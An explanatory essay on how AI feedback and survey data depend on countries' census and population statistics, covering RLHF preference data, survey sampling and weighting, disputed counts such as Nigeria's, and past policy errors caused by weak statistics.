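# Human feedback for AI from countries with weak population statistics

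## What does feedback data need from a country's statistics?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first train them to predict text and then adjust them using people's judgements of the results. Feedback data means those judgements, opinion surveys that developers use for the same purpose, and the demographic labels (country, age, sex, language, ethnic group) attached to either. A developer who presents such data as the views of Cameroonians or Chileans is making a statistical claim. Supporting it requires figures on how many adults live in the country, which regions they live in and which languages they speak. Those figures come from the country's measurement infrastructure, meaning its censuses, registers, household surveys, maps and trained staff.

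### How people's views get into a model

The best-known way to collect human feedback is the paired rating, in which a worker reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Records of these choices are called preference data. As Coyne (2026) describes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the developer combines the verdicts if several workers judged the same responses, trains a reward model on them to predict which response people would prefer, and then tunes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

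In its usual form, which Lambert (2026) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward model gives each response a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If responses A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. If A scores one point higher, it should be chosen about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, averaged over all the comparisons in the dataset. The formula's inputs are a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. It doesn't account for who made the choice or how many other people that person might represent, so a group that supplied nine tenths of the comparisons makes up nine tenths of the average unless the developer corrects for this. AI models now supply many comparisons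 too. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is not public, though leading developers still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

AI researchers also reuse answers from opinion surveys, which pollsters collect for their own purposes. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,362 survey questions and some 70,000 pairs, each matching a population group with its responses. This reduced the gap between predicted and real answers by up to 46% compared with earlier methods.

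Researchers also use surveys as a benchmark for how well a model represents a country's opinions, so any fault in a survey's sample carries over to the benchmark. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked a model from Anthropic, their employer, 2,556 questions from the Pew Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, and compared its answers with each country's. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of American respondents and 83.08% of Russian respondents chose it.

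Demographic labels allow researchers to split or balance either kind of data. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) splits the World Values Survey into groups such as Germans, Latin Americans and liberals (anyone at 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from left to right) and judges a model against each group's answers, which it treats as the truth. "Jury learning", a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues that Coyne discusses, is an example of balancing. It models every rater in a dataset, and the developer must choose which groups should decide the outcome and in what proportions.

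### Whether the data have to represent anyone

Much commercial rating work isn't meant to represent any population, so it doesn't need a census. Lambert describes how developers buy it. A vendor provides workers under contract, both sides agree on detailed instructions, and the comparisons arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A smaller deal costs around half a million dollars. Coyne quotes the OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They selected workers partly for agreement with their own judgements, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Coyne calls this use of raters "extension", because the raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers don't have time to review. Leaving out farmers isn't an error in such data, because nobody claimed that it represented them.

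If a developer treats ratings as evidence of what a community thinks, Coyne argues, the default should be a pool that roughly mirrors that community. If raters get a say because they stand for the public, random or representative selection is, in Coyne's view, part of what gives them any authority. Recruiting such pools is expensive. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) points out that dataset makers must first decide whom the data should represent and then find dozens or even hundreds of raters from that population for every item. In one of its examples, Sap and colleagues gathered toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts.

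### Where the official numbers come from, and how surveys go wrong

A census is a systematic count of everybody in a country, usually every ten years, by household questionnaire or by interviewers at the door. *Disappearing people*, by Espey, Tatem and Thomson, explains that between censuses governments use administrative data and registers of births, deaths and marriages. Administrative data are the figures that schools, clinics and other services report in the course of their work. Household surveys, in which interviewers visit a sample of homes, add detail on health, schooling and living standards where the registers are incomplete. These sources are becoming less separate, and the use of administrative data is among the main changes in the United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for Population and Housing Censuses, Revision 4*, the international standard for census-taking.

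These sources depend on one another. A household survey draws its respondents from a list or map called a sampling frame, which often comes from the last census.

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) describes the two kinds of error that survey statisticians distinguish. Errors of representation affect who is included. Some people are missing from the sampling frame (coverage error), some are left out of the sample by chance (sampling error), some refuse to take part, and reweighting the answers afterwards can introduce more errors. Errors of measurement affect what is recorded. A question may fail to capture the intended idea, a respondent may forget or prefer not to tell the truth (response error), and a clerk may code the reply wrongly.

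More respondents will reduce sampling error but not other errors, such as bias in who is reached and who replies. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, give the standard example. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, sent a poll to 10 million people, got about 2.4 million replies and predicted that Alfred Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won easily. Its lists of readers, telephone owners and club members left out many poorer voters. Later research attributes even more of the error to who chose to reply.

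### One rater, from census to training example

Awa is an imaginary rater who farms in the rural part of a northern province. A developer hires a survey organisation to find 1,200 adults who together represent her country. They will compare model responses and answer opinion questions. The project and its figures are also invented, but the procedures are mostly those of Afrobarometer, a research network that polls in more than 35 African countries, and of Gallup, whose World Poll covers more than 150 countries and areas.

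Awa starts as part of a total in a census table. Afrobarometer's *Round 9 Survey Manual* (2022) requires the team to know the number of people aged 18 and over, their distribution across regions, and the urban-rural split within each region. If the census is more than about five years old, the team asks the statistics office for official projections, or a demographer for growth rates, and adjusts them by region and by urban and rural area. If there are no figures for adults, the team uses the total population. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) and the U.S. Census Bureau's *International Database* also provide outside estimates of national totals, but they are a poor independent check because the Census Bureau builds its estimates from other countries' censuses, surveys and administrative records.

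The sampling frame is the census office's list of enumeration areas, the small areas into which it divides the country for counting. Under Afrobarometer's *Sampling principles and weighting*, an area's chance of selection rises with its population wherever possible. Where population figures are missing, Gallup uses simple random sampling. Suppose Awa's village has 200 adults, another has 2,000, and interviewers hold eight interviews in whichever they visit. If both villages are equally likely to be chosen, each adult in Awa's village is ten times as likely to be interviewed as each adult in the larger one. Correcting for this afterwards requires the missing population figures.

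Some people are never in the sampling frame. Afrobarometer leaves out prisons, barracks, hospitals and student dormitories. Gallup leaves out nomads, homeless people, and some places that interviewers can reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat. If the developer recruits online instead, the frame covers only people with internet access, as Sarig and colleagues observe, or only the users of one platform.

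The next step is to set the quota, the number of interviews for each place. *How we know what people think* (2023), which Afrobarometer's team wrote for the newspaper The Continent, explains that quotas are proportional to population, so if 10% of the population lives in the urban parts of a province, those parts get 120 of 1,200 interviews. If a twelve-year-old census put 4% of adults in the rural part of Awa's province, the quota is 48 interviews, or six enumeration areas at eight interviews each. If the true share has since risen to 6%, the quota should be 72 interviews in nine areas. Population projections correct this error only if their growth rates are right. Afrobarometer needs no statistic for sex, because interviewers alternate between men and women.

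Very few of the countries where Afrobarometer works offer a public list of residents, which would make recruitment easy. Instead, interviewers walk from a random starting point, counting houses and stopping at the fifth and the tenth. At each one, they list the adults of the required sex and use a tablet to pick one. If that person is out, the interviewer comes back once. If the person is still away, the interviewer replaces the household with the one next door.

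Whether Awa can answer in her own language may depend on another official figure, the share of the population that speaks it as a first language. The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15% of a population, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). A language recorded at 14% in an old count can be left out even if its share is now above 15%. Gallup translates into each country's "major conversational languages", which it has to identify by judgement instead of a set figure.

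The respondent's answer then needs labels that describe her. "Rural" follows the census office's definition, which varies by country, so Afrobarometer asks its local partners to report theirs. Her ethnic group is whichever one she tells the interviewer. For schooling, Gallup uses each country's own categories for weighting and groups them into three to compare countries. Eight years of school or fewer puts her in the lowest group. Where there are no official categories, researchers have to use their own list.

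A survey weight sets how many people a respondent's answer represents. For a rural respondent, Afrobarometer's *Weights Protocol* (2022) calculates the weight from the populations of her enumeration area and the rural part of her province, so the figures used to set the quota also affect the weight. Gallup also adjusts its samples to census totals for sex and age and, "where reliable data are available", for education or socioeconomic status. Where such data are unavailable, educated respondents can remain overrepresented in the results. Sarig and colleagues note that a better survey can replace the census as the benchmark, but that weights cannot make up for a large gap in the sampling frame. They give the example of a survey of North America that interviews only people in the United States, which no weighting can make representative of Canadians.

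Finally, Awa's answer becomes a line in a file. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), each training example is one respondent's answer to one question. Her sampling weight may well be lost at this step. Oh (2026) reports in *Survey-aware Machine Learning* that models trained on complex health surveys often don't use the sampling weights. Durmus and colleagues calculate a country's answer without weights, dividing the number of respondents who chose an option by the number who answered, so every respondent counts equally.

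If a group is underrepresented in the feedback data, a reward model can learn the opposite of the country's overall preference. In a hypothetical country where half the adults are rural, suppose 80% of rural adults and 40% of urban adults prefer response A to response B, so 60% of all adults prefer A. If rural people supply only a tenth of the comparisons, A wins just 44% of them, and the reward model learns to score B higher.

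### No count, a disputed count, an unused count

Some countries have no recent census. For *The Quality of Democracy and Governance in Cameroon*, Afrobarometer interviewed 1,200 Cameroonians in early 2015, using the 2005 census as its sampling frame. Espey and colleagues describe models that use building outlines from satellite images to help estimate the population of the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a recent census has not been possible.

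A recent census can also be disputed, and Espey and colleagues report two cases. In South Africa, a post-enumeration survey, a smaller second count to estimate how many people the first one missed, put the undercount in the 2022 census at up to 31%. In Pakistan, minority groups complained that the census had missed many of their members. A dataset maker using such a census must decide whether to trust the official number.

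Other gaps have nothing to do with the statistics office. Gallup's 2006 poll of Chile left out the areas that the census defined as rural, even though the census had counted them, according to Gallup's *World Poll Dataset Details*. The model that Durmus and colleagues tested had learned helpfulness mainly from North American raters, whose demographics roughly matched the US census. A better census in Chad or Pakistan would not have changed who the raters were.

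It can be hard to tell from a dataset alone whether the sample or the official population figures are inaccurate. Gallup's 2006 sample in Chad, which left out the east of the country because of fighting, contained more people with secondary schooling than the company expected from its weighting data. Gallup lists several possible reasons, including the choice of households, respondents who misreported their education, and "dated population information". Weighting to the official figures helped if the sample was inaccurate, but it made a sound sample less accurate if the figures were out of date.

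## How incomplete are the world's population counts?

Countries take their censuses in ten-year rounds, and the 2020 round ran from 2015 to 2024. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Results from the Third UNSD Survey on the 2020 Round* (2025) lists 204 countries or areas that held a census in those years, with 85% of the world's population. In the 2010 round, 214 countries or areas held one, with about 93% of the population. Espey and colleagues report in *Science* (June 2025) that 24 of the 204, with roughly a quarter of the world's people, had not released their results by July 2024.

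The 85% figure is probably too high. India has more than a sixth of the world's people and last counted them in 2011, so coverage could not have exceeded about 83% even if every other country had held a census. It is also unlikely that 24 countries hold a quarter of the world's people unless India is one of them. The UN's tally may therefore treat India as counted.

Lack of money and the pandemic explain much of the shortfall. Of the 65 countries that told the Statistics Division they had moved their census date, 51 gave COVID-19 as a reason. Of the 17 responding countries that held no census, 65% blamed a lack of budget. But only 155 of the 239 countries and areas that the division follows answered the survey. Statistics offices in war zones are unlikely to prioritize questionnaires, so the survey may understate the effect of conflict. Espey and colleagues name Lebanon, Libya, Somalia, Sudan,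 Syria and Yemen as places where fighting prevented or severely limited a count.

In the 2020 round, 39 African states held a census and 15 did not, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Status of the 2020 round of population and housing censuses in Africa* (2024). That is eight fewer censuses than in the previous round. Elections, funding gaps, insecurity or lockdowns delayed 17 of the 39. Espey and colleagues report the commission's estimate that one in three Africans went uncounted, either because their country held no census or because its census missed them.

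Some late censuses have since gone ahead. Iraq released the results of its 2024 census in 2025, and Guinea began its fourth census the same year, according to East View's *Global Census Archive Spotlight* (2025). The outlook for the next round is mixed at best. UNFPA (2026), the UN's population agency, which supported about 160 countries in the 2020 round, reports that international funding is shrinking and public participation is falling. It also warns that preparations in countries in crisis can take so long that the equipment becomes obsolete.

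A new census can change a country's official population figure substantially. Togo First's *UN revises Togo population data* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the UN used Togo's 2022 census to cut its estimate of that year's population from around 9.1 million to 8.07 million, a correction of nearly 12%. Paraguay's 2022 census found 6.1 million people, 1.4 million fewer than projected from the 2012 census, according to Asterisk's *Why Governments Can’t Count*. A developer who weighted countries by population would have given Togo about an eighth too much influence using the old figure. Within Togo, though, a wrong total does no harm as long as each region, age group and language has the right share.

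### What a second count can repair

For a post-enumeration survey, the statistics office draws a sample of enumeration areas soon after the census and sends in interviewers who work independently of the first team. They list everyone who lived there on the census date. Clerks or software then compare the two lists person by person. If the census counted C people in those areas, the survey counted P, and M people appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the true population is:

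N = C × P / M

Suppose the census counted 690 people in the sampled areas, the survey counted 800, and 552 are on both lists. The census therefore counted 552 of the survey's 800 people, or 69%. If it counted the same share of everyone there, its 690 people are 69% of a population of 1,000, and the undercount is 31%.

The upper estimate for South Africa's 2022 census is that it missed 31% of the population. At that rate, each person counted has to stand for about 1.45 people (1 divided by 0.69) to bring the count up to the estimated total.

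The formula depends on two conditions that are hard to meet. First, people missed by the census must be no more likely than others to be missed by the survey. If another 100 people in the example avoid both teams, perhaps because they have no legal right to be there, the three inputs stay the same and the estimate is still 1,000, although the true population is 1,100. Second, clerks must match the records accurately. If they overlook 50 of the 552 true matches because of misspelled names or wrong ages, the estimate rises to 1,100, although only 1,000 people live there. A large undercount leaves more to be estimated, so both kinds of error matter more in South Africa than in a country whose census missed 2%.

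Adjustment can correct a national total, and it can correct the shares of provinces or age groups if the survey is big enough to estimate a separate undercount for each. It can't correct the shares of groups whose undercount nobody estimated separately. Suppose a province has 100,000 people, of whom 60,000 speak language A and 40,000 speak language B. The census reaches 80% of A speakers and 50% of B speakers, so it counts 48,000 and 20,000. Speakers of B are now 29% of the count instead of 40%. Multiplying both groups by the same factor brings the total back to 100,000 but leaves B at 29%, so a developer who uses the adjusted table to recruit raters by language will recruit too few B speakers. The census also didn't interview the missing 32,000 people, so anything the adjusted census reports about their schooling or religion is based on people who were easier to find.

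Such corrections are common, but the published figures often don't show them. Among the countries that answered the United Nations Statistics Division, 47% ran a post-enumeration survey, and in Africa 71% did. Before publication, 43% adjusted their count and 48% did not. The UN recommends that countries that adjust publish both figures, but 63% of those that adjusted published only the adjusted one. Anyone using such a census as a population benchmark can't tell from the main tables how much of the total was estimated. South Africa's error is well known because its statisticians measured it, and countries that never checked may have errors at least as large.

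### Nigeria's disputed population

Nigeria's last census was in 2006, and many people inside and outside the country doubt it. *A lot of population numbers are fake*, a January 2026 blog essay by Oks, explains the incentives to inflate the count. A state's share of the national population determines how many seats it has in parliament and how much of the country's oil revenue it receives. If one of ten states with 10 million people each reports 12 million, its share rises from 10% to 11.8% at the expense of the other nine. If all ten report 12 million, each state's share is still 10%, but the national count is 20 million too high.

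Disputes over Nigeria's census results began soon after independence in 1960. The 1962 census found more people in the south than in the north. Northern politicians dominated the government, which ordered another count for 1963 that found an extra eight million northerners. Officials never published the results of the 1973 census, and the next one took place in 1991. Oks considers the 1991 census the most credible of the series, although many states reported that every household had exactly nine members, the number of names that fit on the first page of the census form. Its total was about 30% below what people had expected.

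Nigeria's 2006 census counted 140 million people. Each state's share of the population was exactly the same as in 1991, which is hard to believe after fifteen years of migration to the cities. It also meant that no seats or revenue had to move between states. Lagos State rejected its count of about 9 million and ran its own, which Oks describes as technically illegal, and found 17.5 million. Clashes around the census killed at least ten people. A later head of the National Population Commission, which runs the census, said that "no census has been credible in Nigeria since 1816", and the president soon dismissed him.

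Official and UN figures for Nigeria's population in recent years range from about 220 million to 240 million. Some sceptics think the true number is nearer 170–180 million. They argue that state governments had strong incentives to inflate the 2006 figures, and that the estimates in use in 1991 turned out to be far too high. They also point to records that include fewer people than the official population would suggest. About 104 million Nigerians had a national identity number at the end of 2023, less than half the official population. Oks adds that few SIM cards are registered for a country of that size, that voter turnout is usually in the 20s or low 30s per cent, against 50 or 60 per cent in Ghana, Cameroon and Burkina Faso, and that birth rates seem to be falling faster than demographers expected.

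Most of these signs have another explanation. Identity registration in 2023 ranged from 78% of the projected population in Kaduna to 21% in Ebonyi. Nonexistent people could explain that difference only if they were extraordinarily concentrated in Ebonyi, and poor access to registration offices is a simpler explanation. SIM card counts are poor evidence for either a larger or a smaller population, since many Nigerians carry two or more. Turnout is normally a percentage of registered voters, so it can be low because the electoral roll is padded or because people have given up on elections, regardless of whether the census was accurate. Falling birth rates do matter, but only for growth since 2006.

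Nigeria's population had to grow by 2.8% a year to get from 140 million in the 2006 census to the UN's 237.5 million in 2025. If it grew at that rate but reached only 175 million, as the sceptics suggest, then Nigeria had about 103 million people in 2006 and the census overcounted by more than a third. If the census was right, reaching 175 million took growth of only 1.2% a year, which is very slow for a country with birth rates as high as Nigeria's. Both could be partly true, but slower growth alone can't plausibly explain a gap of about 60 million people.

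The best evidence on the other side comes from records of mosquito net distribution. In 2022 and 2023, Nigeria's malaria programme distributed bednets in nine states and recorded how many people lived in each household. *Modelled gridded population estimates for Nigeria 2025 (version 3.0)* (2025), by WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, used these records to model the number of people per building, then applied the model to buildings across the country. It estimated a population of 237.3 million, with a 95% interval from 233.6 million to 243.7 million. The team made this estimate before scaling its map to the UN total, so the scaling does not explain why it is so close to the UN's 237.5 million. Oks notes that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that funds nets, also has records suggesting that official counts may be too low.

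Net distribution has its own incentive problem because larger households can receive more nets. Campaigns limit this by capping the nets per household, often at three or four, and by sending a second team to check some of the records. WorldPop still had to drop 477 of the 2,589 wards in its data because they reported far too many people for their buildings. That removed the obvious cases, but if households in the remaining wards overstated their size by a quarter, the true figure would be about 190 million. The published interval doesn't allow for this kind of error. For the true figure to be 175 million, the average overstatement would have to be more than a third, in records that had already passed a check against the buildings. That seems unlikely, though a true figure somewhat below 237 million would not be surprising. Oks considers anything from 180 million to 260 million possible.

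For feedback data, the dispute over Lagos matters more than the dispute over the total, because if every state inflated its count by the same percentage, a sample based on the official shares would still be correct. But if Lagos really had 17.5 million people in 2006 and the other states' figures were right, its share of the population was 11.8% instead of 6.4%. A survey of 1,200 people would then need 141 interviews in Lagos instead of 77. The other states' figures were probably wrong too, so nobody can say which quota is closer to the correct one.

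A developer who checks the UN population total against another source may find numbers based on that same total. WorldPop, for example, scales its published map to match it. WorldPop also gives an age and sex breakdown for squares of about 100 metres, but it takes the proportions from the National Population Commission's projections for whole states in 2022. Every square in a state therefore has the same proportions, so a developer can't use them to find out whether one town in the state has a younger population than another.

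A new census could settle some of this, but Nigeria has not set a date for one since it indefinitely postponed the count planned for 2023. By then the government had bought more than 760,000 digital devices, and preparations had cost nearly ₦200 billion, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Hits 20 Years Without Census* (2026). In 2024 the commission's chairman was worried that the devices' batteries would run down. Only the president can proclaim a census date. The current president, Bola Tinubu, led the protest against the 2006 results when he was governor of Lagos. The general election due in 2027 also makes this an awkward time for a count. In April 2026 the government began an 18-month programme to modernise its national map database, which WorldPop's *Mapping Nigeria’s Future* (2026) presents as a step towards a census. In July a senator announced plans for a law that would require a census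 every ten years, as The Nigerian Observer's *NASS to push bill for fixed 10-year census cycle* (2026) reports.

### Papua New Guinea, Congo and India

Papua New Guinea's government distrusted its 2011 census so much that it based its 2022 population estimate, 9.4 million, on the 2000 census. Late in 2022, a newspaper obtained an unpublished UN report that put the population at 17 million. The prime minister said he didn't know whether it was 17, 13 or 10 million. The Lowy Institute's *PNG needs census not more population estimates* gives reasons to doubt the UN figure. The UN estimate reportedly relied on satellite modelling, which works poorly in a country where 92 of 96 districts are rural, and it may have used household sizes from the discredited 2011 census. Papua New Guinea held a new census in 2024. Oks writes that the results broadly supported the government's estimate, but critics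 say this census also missed many people.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo last held a census in 1984, before most Congolese alive today were born. Estimates of its population in 2020 range from 73 million to 104 million, and the U.S. Census Bureau could not work out how the national statistics office had arrived at its figure of 94.9 million.

The main problem with India's census data is their age, not their accuracy. Asterisk notes that later checks suggest the 2011 census may have missed up to 28 million people. That is a little over 2% of the total, which would be an excellent result in most of the countries above. But the census due in 2021 did not take place, and the government later set March 2027 as the reference date for most of the country. In late 2026, a developer who wants a pool of Indian raters to match the population by state, language or schooling still relies on fifteen-year-old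 tables or projections based on them.

### The surveys between censuses

Demographers update an old census by adding births, subtracting deaths and allowing for migration. Where registers of births and deaths are incomplete, they take birth and death rates from household surveys. The most important of these were the Demographic and Health Surveys, which covered 90 countries over four decades. The United States launched them and paid for most of the work. They recorded age, sex and schooling as well as infant deaths and access to maternity care. Espey and colleagues report that the Trump administration ended the programme in February 2025. The Gates Foundation, already a smaller funder, has since paid to revive part of it, but in 2026 the programme is narrower than before.

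Other donors may not be ready to fill the gap. The Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys, run by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, cover 112 countries, but their future is uncertain as aid budgets fall. Britain, France and the Netherlands have been moving development money to defence. The loss of survey data affects AI feedback data in two ways. Population projections become less reliable without recent birth and death rates, and pollsters have fewer recent figures for weighting respondents by education. No one has measured how much either effect changes an AI dataset.

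Censuses in rich countries miss people too. The 2020 US census undercounted Latinos by 4.99%, more than three times the rate in 2010, according to Espey and colleagues. The effect on a rater pool is small. If Latinos make up 19% of the population and the census counted everyone else correctly, a pool of 1,000 people that matches the census will have about eight Latinos too few. Anthropic's early raters roughly matched the US census, so the undercount itself would have caused an error of about this size at most.

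The United States also has a post-enumeration survey that reveals errors in its census, and a statistics office with the staff to study them. But its Census Bureau depends on politics and public trust like any other. In 2026 Americans were still disputing how the bureau should run its next count, including whether it should leave out immigrants without legal status. Espey and colleagues point out that where people fear immigration enforcement, they can see a government worker with a questionnaire as a threat. Some of those households may stop answering regardless of which rules the bureau adopts.

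## How have wrong national statistics misled policy?

Governments and aid agencies have relied on weak statistics for much longer than AI developers have. Economists have traced some of the resulting mistakes from the original figure to the decision it affected. Nobody has yet done this for feedback data.

### Economies measured with old information

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and no statistics office can measure all of it every year. Morten Jerven, an economic historian who has studied African statistics offices, describes the usual method in World Politics Review's *Going Missing*. The office picks a benchmark year for which it has unusually good information, such as a new survey of households, farms or factories, and works out how much each sector produced that year. It then updates the figures annually using whatever indicators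 it has. One shortcut is to assume that food production grows at the same rate as the rural population. A country that overestimates its rural population growth will then overestimate the growth of its harvests. The shortcut also makes food output per rural person look constant, however good or bad the farming has been.

Rebasing means recalculating GDP with a newer base year and newer information about what the economy contains. Suppose a country's base year is 1993, when farming produced 60 units and shops and transport produced 40. By 2006, the statistics office estimates from its indicators that farming has grown to 80 and shops and transport to 70, for a total of 150. A new survey then confirms the 80 for farming but finds that shops and transport produce 100, and that phone companies and other businesses that barely existed in 1993 produce another 60, for a total of 240. Reported GDP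 rises by 60% when the office publishes the new series, although nobody has earned any more money.

An old base can also distort growth. If the new businesses grow by 20% a year and everything else grows by 4%, the old series shows 4% growth and the new one shows 8%.

On 5 November 2010, Ghana announced that it had revised its GDP from $15.7 billion to $25.6 billion, a rise of 63%, according to Center for Global Development's *Ghana Says, Hey, Guess What?* (2010). Telecoms and other services turned out to be much bigger than expected. Marginal Revolution's *Ghana “fact” of the day* (2012) quotes Jerven's figure of about $13 billion in missed economic activity, though the two GDP totals differ by only $9.9 billion. Some of the increase may also have come from new definitions. *Ghana’s new national income data series* (Tribe and Huq, 2019) notes that the revision moved the base year from 1993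 to 2006 and replaced the UN's 1968 accounting rules with its 1993 rules.

The revision moved Ghana from the low-income to the lower-middle-income group. For three decades, its largest creditor had been the International Development Association, the part of the World Bank that lends to poor countries on easy terms. Moss and Majerowicz's *No Longer Poor* explains that rebasing and rapid growth together put Ghana above the association's income limit. If the new figure was right, Ghana may have qualified for cheap loans for longer than the rules intended, because its statisticians had missed so many businesses. The new figure soon went out of date too, and a later change to a 2013 base raised Ghana's GDP for 2017 by another 26%, according to Oxford Business Group's *GDP rebasing improves Ghana’s economic outlook*.

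Nigeria waited 20 years to rebase its GDP. When it did, in 2014, its estimated GDP for 2013 rose by 89% to about $510 billion, making it Africa's largest economy. In Tafirenyika's interview *African statistics have come of age* (2015), Pali Lehohla, then head of South Africa's statistics office, said he thought Nigeria had been relying on its oil output and ignoring other industries, such as film.

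The Center for Global Development put Nigeria's new income per person at $2,700, above the $1,200 limit for cheap loans from the development banks, and expected those loans to end quickly. But the new figure was 89% higher than the old one, which implies an old income of about $1,430, so Nigeria was probably over the limit already. Income per person also depends on Nigeria's disputed population. If the true population is a quarter smaller than the official one, true income per person is a third higher than the official figure.

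A revision in one large country can change the figures for a whole region. Jerven calculated in 2012 that if Nigeria's GDP doubled, the region's GDP would rise by more than 15%. Quartz's *Africa’s collective GDP is at least a third larger than officials say* reports African Development Bank figures from around the time of Nigeria's revision, which show that only 10 of 54 African countries had a base year from the previous five years and that rebasing raised GDP by 30% on average. If an investor compared the GDP of two African economies in those years, the difference may have reflected the age of their base years more than their actual size.

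In *GDP numbers in poor countries are usually fake*, Oks asks how good the numbers can be if a better method nearly doubles them. The large revisions are strong evidence that the old figures were inaccurate, but not that anyone faked them. In the example above, honest statisticians using an old survey produce a GDP figure that has to rise by 60%. Jerven, a critic of the old figures, also rejects the idea that Ghana's revision had a hidden political purpose.

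### How estimates come to look like measurements

International databases often contain figures for things that a country has never measured. The UN database that tracked the Millennium Development Goals, a set of UN targets for 2015, appeared to have data on maternal mortality for 79% of developing countries. Most of these figures were estimates by international agencies. Only 11% of developing countries had a figure from any other source, according to the Center for Global Development's *Delivering on the Data Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2014).

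Poverty figures had a similar problem. The World Bank's chief economist for Africa said that 39 African countries had internationally comparable poverty estimates for 2005, but that only 11 had comparable data from the same year. For the rest, analysts extrapolated from other years, in Botswana's case from as far back as 1993.

Such estimates can be reasonable, but they can mislead researchers who treat them as observations. Suppose a survey found a poverty rate of 50% in 1993, and an agency assumes that poverty falls by one percentage point for every 2% of economic growth. If the economy has grown by 20% by 2005, the agency's database will show a poverty rate of 40% for that year. A researcher who compares growth with poverty across many countries with such estimates will find the relationship that the agency assumed.

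In an article defending his book *Poor Numbers*, Jerven observes that scholars who may never trust a number from Sudan or Ghana will use the same number once the World Bank has republished it. Even the age of the underlying data can be hard to determine. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund published a table of base years for 45 African countries, and the African Development Bank published one for 34, but the two tables disagreed.

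Anyone building a rater pool across dozens of countries will probably take education levels or age groups from an international database. These figures can look much more detailed than the data behind them, as WorldPop's age breakdown for Nigeria does.

### Paying for vaccinations and pupils

In 2000 Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poor countries, began offering governments $20 for each additional child they vaccinated. A child counted only after a third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). Governments reported the numbers themselves, using administrative data from clinics.

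Gavi paid countries based on how many additional children they reported vaccinating. *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared these reports with household surveys. Countries had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the surveys indicated only 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million, when the survey figures would have justified about $150 million. Six countries overstated their increase by a factor of four, another ten overstated it by more than a factor of two, and eight understated it. In Niger and Mali, official coverage was almost 100%, but survey estimates were closer to 50%.

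Clinics might have been exaggerating before the payments began. To test whether the payments were a cause, Sandefur and Glassman (2015), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, looked for a change after they started, using measles vaccination as a comparison because Gavi's scheme didn't reward it. After 2000, official DTP3 coverage rose relative to survey estimates, while the gap for measles stayed about the same. Worse record-keeping should have changed both gaps. In *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, their summary for the Center for Global Development, they put the resulting overestimate of DTP3 coverage at 5% across 41 African countries.

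A 5% error in reported coverage can produce a much larger error in the reported increase. This difference in what the two studies measured, along with the different countries they covered, can help explain why one found an error of 5% and the other found reports of nearly twice as many additional children as the surveys showed. Suppose true coverage rises from 70% to 75%, and the government reports the first figure correctly but the second 5% too high, at 78.75%. The reported increase is then 8.75 percentage points instead of 5, and Gavi, which paid for the increase, would have paid 75% too much.

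Gavi replied that no single source was a gold standard, and that surveys may give lower figures because mothers have to remember when and how often their children were vaccinated. Forgetting is a real problem with a three-dose vaccine and could explain a constant gap between surveys and clinic records, but it doesn't easily explain a gap that widened after the payments started. Gavi also had sensible reasons for using government data, since they were available sooner and it wanted to help governments improve them. It pointed out that Lim and colleagues had found no misuse of funds, but it suspended further payments while experts reviewed the evidence.

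Vaccination rates can also be wrong even when every clinic reports honestly, because they depend on population figures. Suppose clinics in a district vaccinate 90,000 children. If projections from an old census put the number of children at 100,000, coverage is 90%. If there are really 120,000, coverage is 75%, and a health ministry that trusts the projections will overlook 20,000 unvaccinated children. Overestimating the number of children can lead to wasted vaccines. The Center for Global Development notes that this waste matters little for measles vaccine at $0.03 a dose, but newer vaccines from Gavi cost about $3.50 a dose and require several doses.

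Schools in Kenya had a similar incentive after 2003, when the government abolished primary school fees and instead gave schools a grant for each pupil, so a school that reported more pupils would receive more money. Education ministry figures showed substantial growth in enrolment, while household surveys showed little or none. *Why Did Abolishing Fees Not Increase Public School Enrollment in Kenya?* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2011) found no increase in the net enrolment rate of public schools. Many families had moved to private schools, partly because better-off parents took their children out of public schools as poorer pupils arrived. A minister who relied on the official figures would have concluded that free schooling had greatly increased enrolment.

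Kenya was one of the worst of several cases. Sandefur and Glassman used 46 surveys from 21 African countries and found that official enrolment growth was on average 3.1 percentage points, or about a third, higher than growth in the surveys. They found no such bias outside Africa. Before countries abolished school fees, official enrolment was 2.4 points above the survey figure, and the gap grew by roughly ten points afterwards. Registers can include pupils who have stopped attending or who have signed up at two schools, so they don't measure quite the same thing as surveys. But that was also true before the grants, so it can't explain such a large change unless free schooling itself made registers less accurate.

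Sandefur and Glassman distinguish the vaccination case, in which governments misreported to foreign donors, from the school case, in which schools misled their own governments. An AI developer who buys ratings through a vendor is in much the same position as Kenya's education ministry, since interviewers and raters paid for each completed answer have a reason to invent some.

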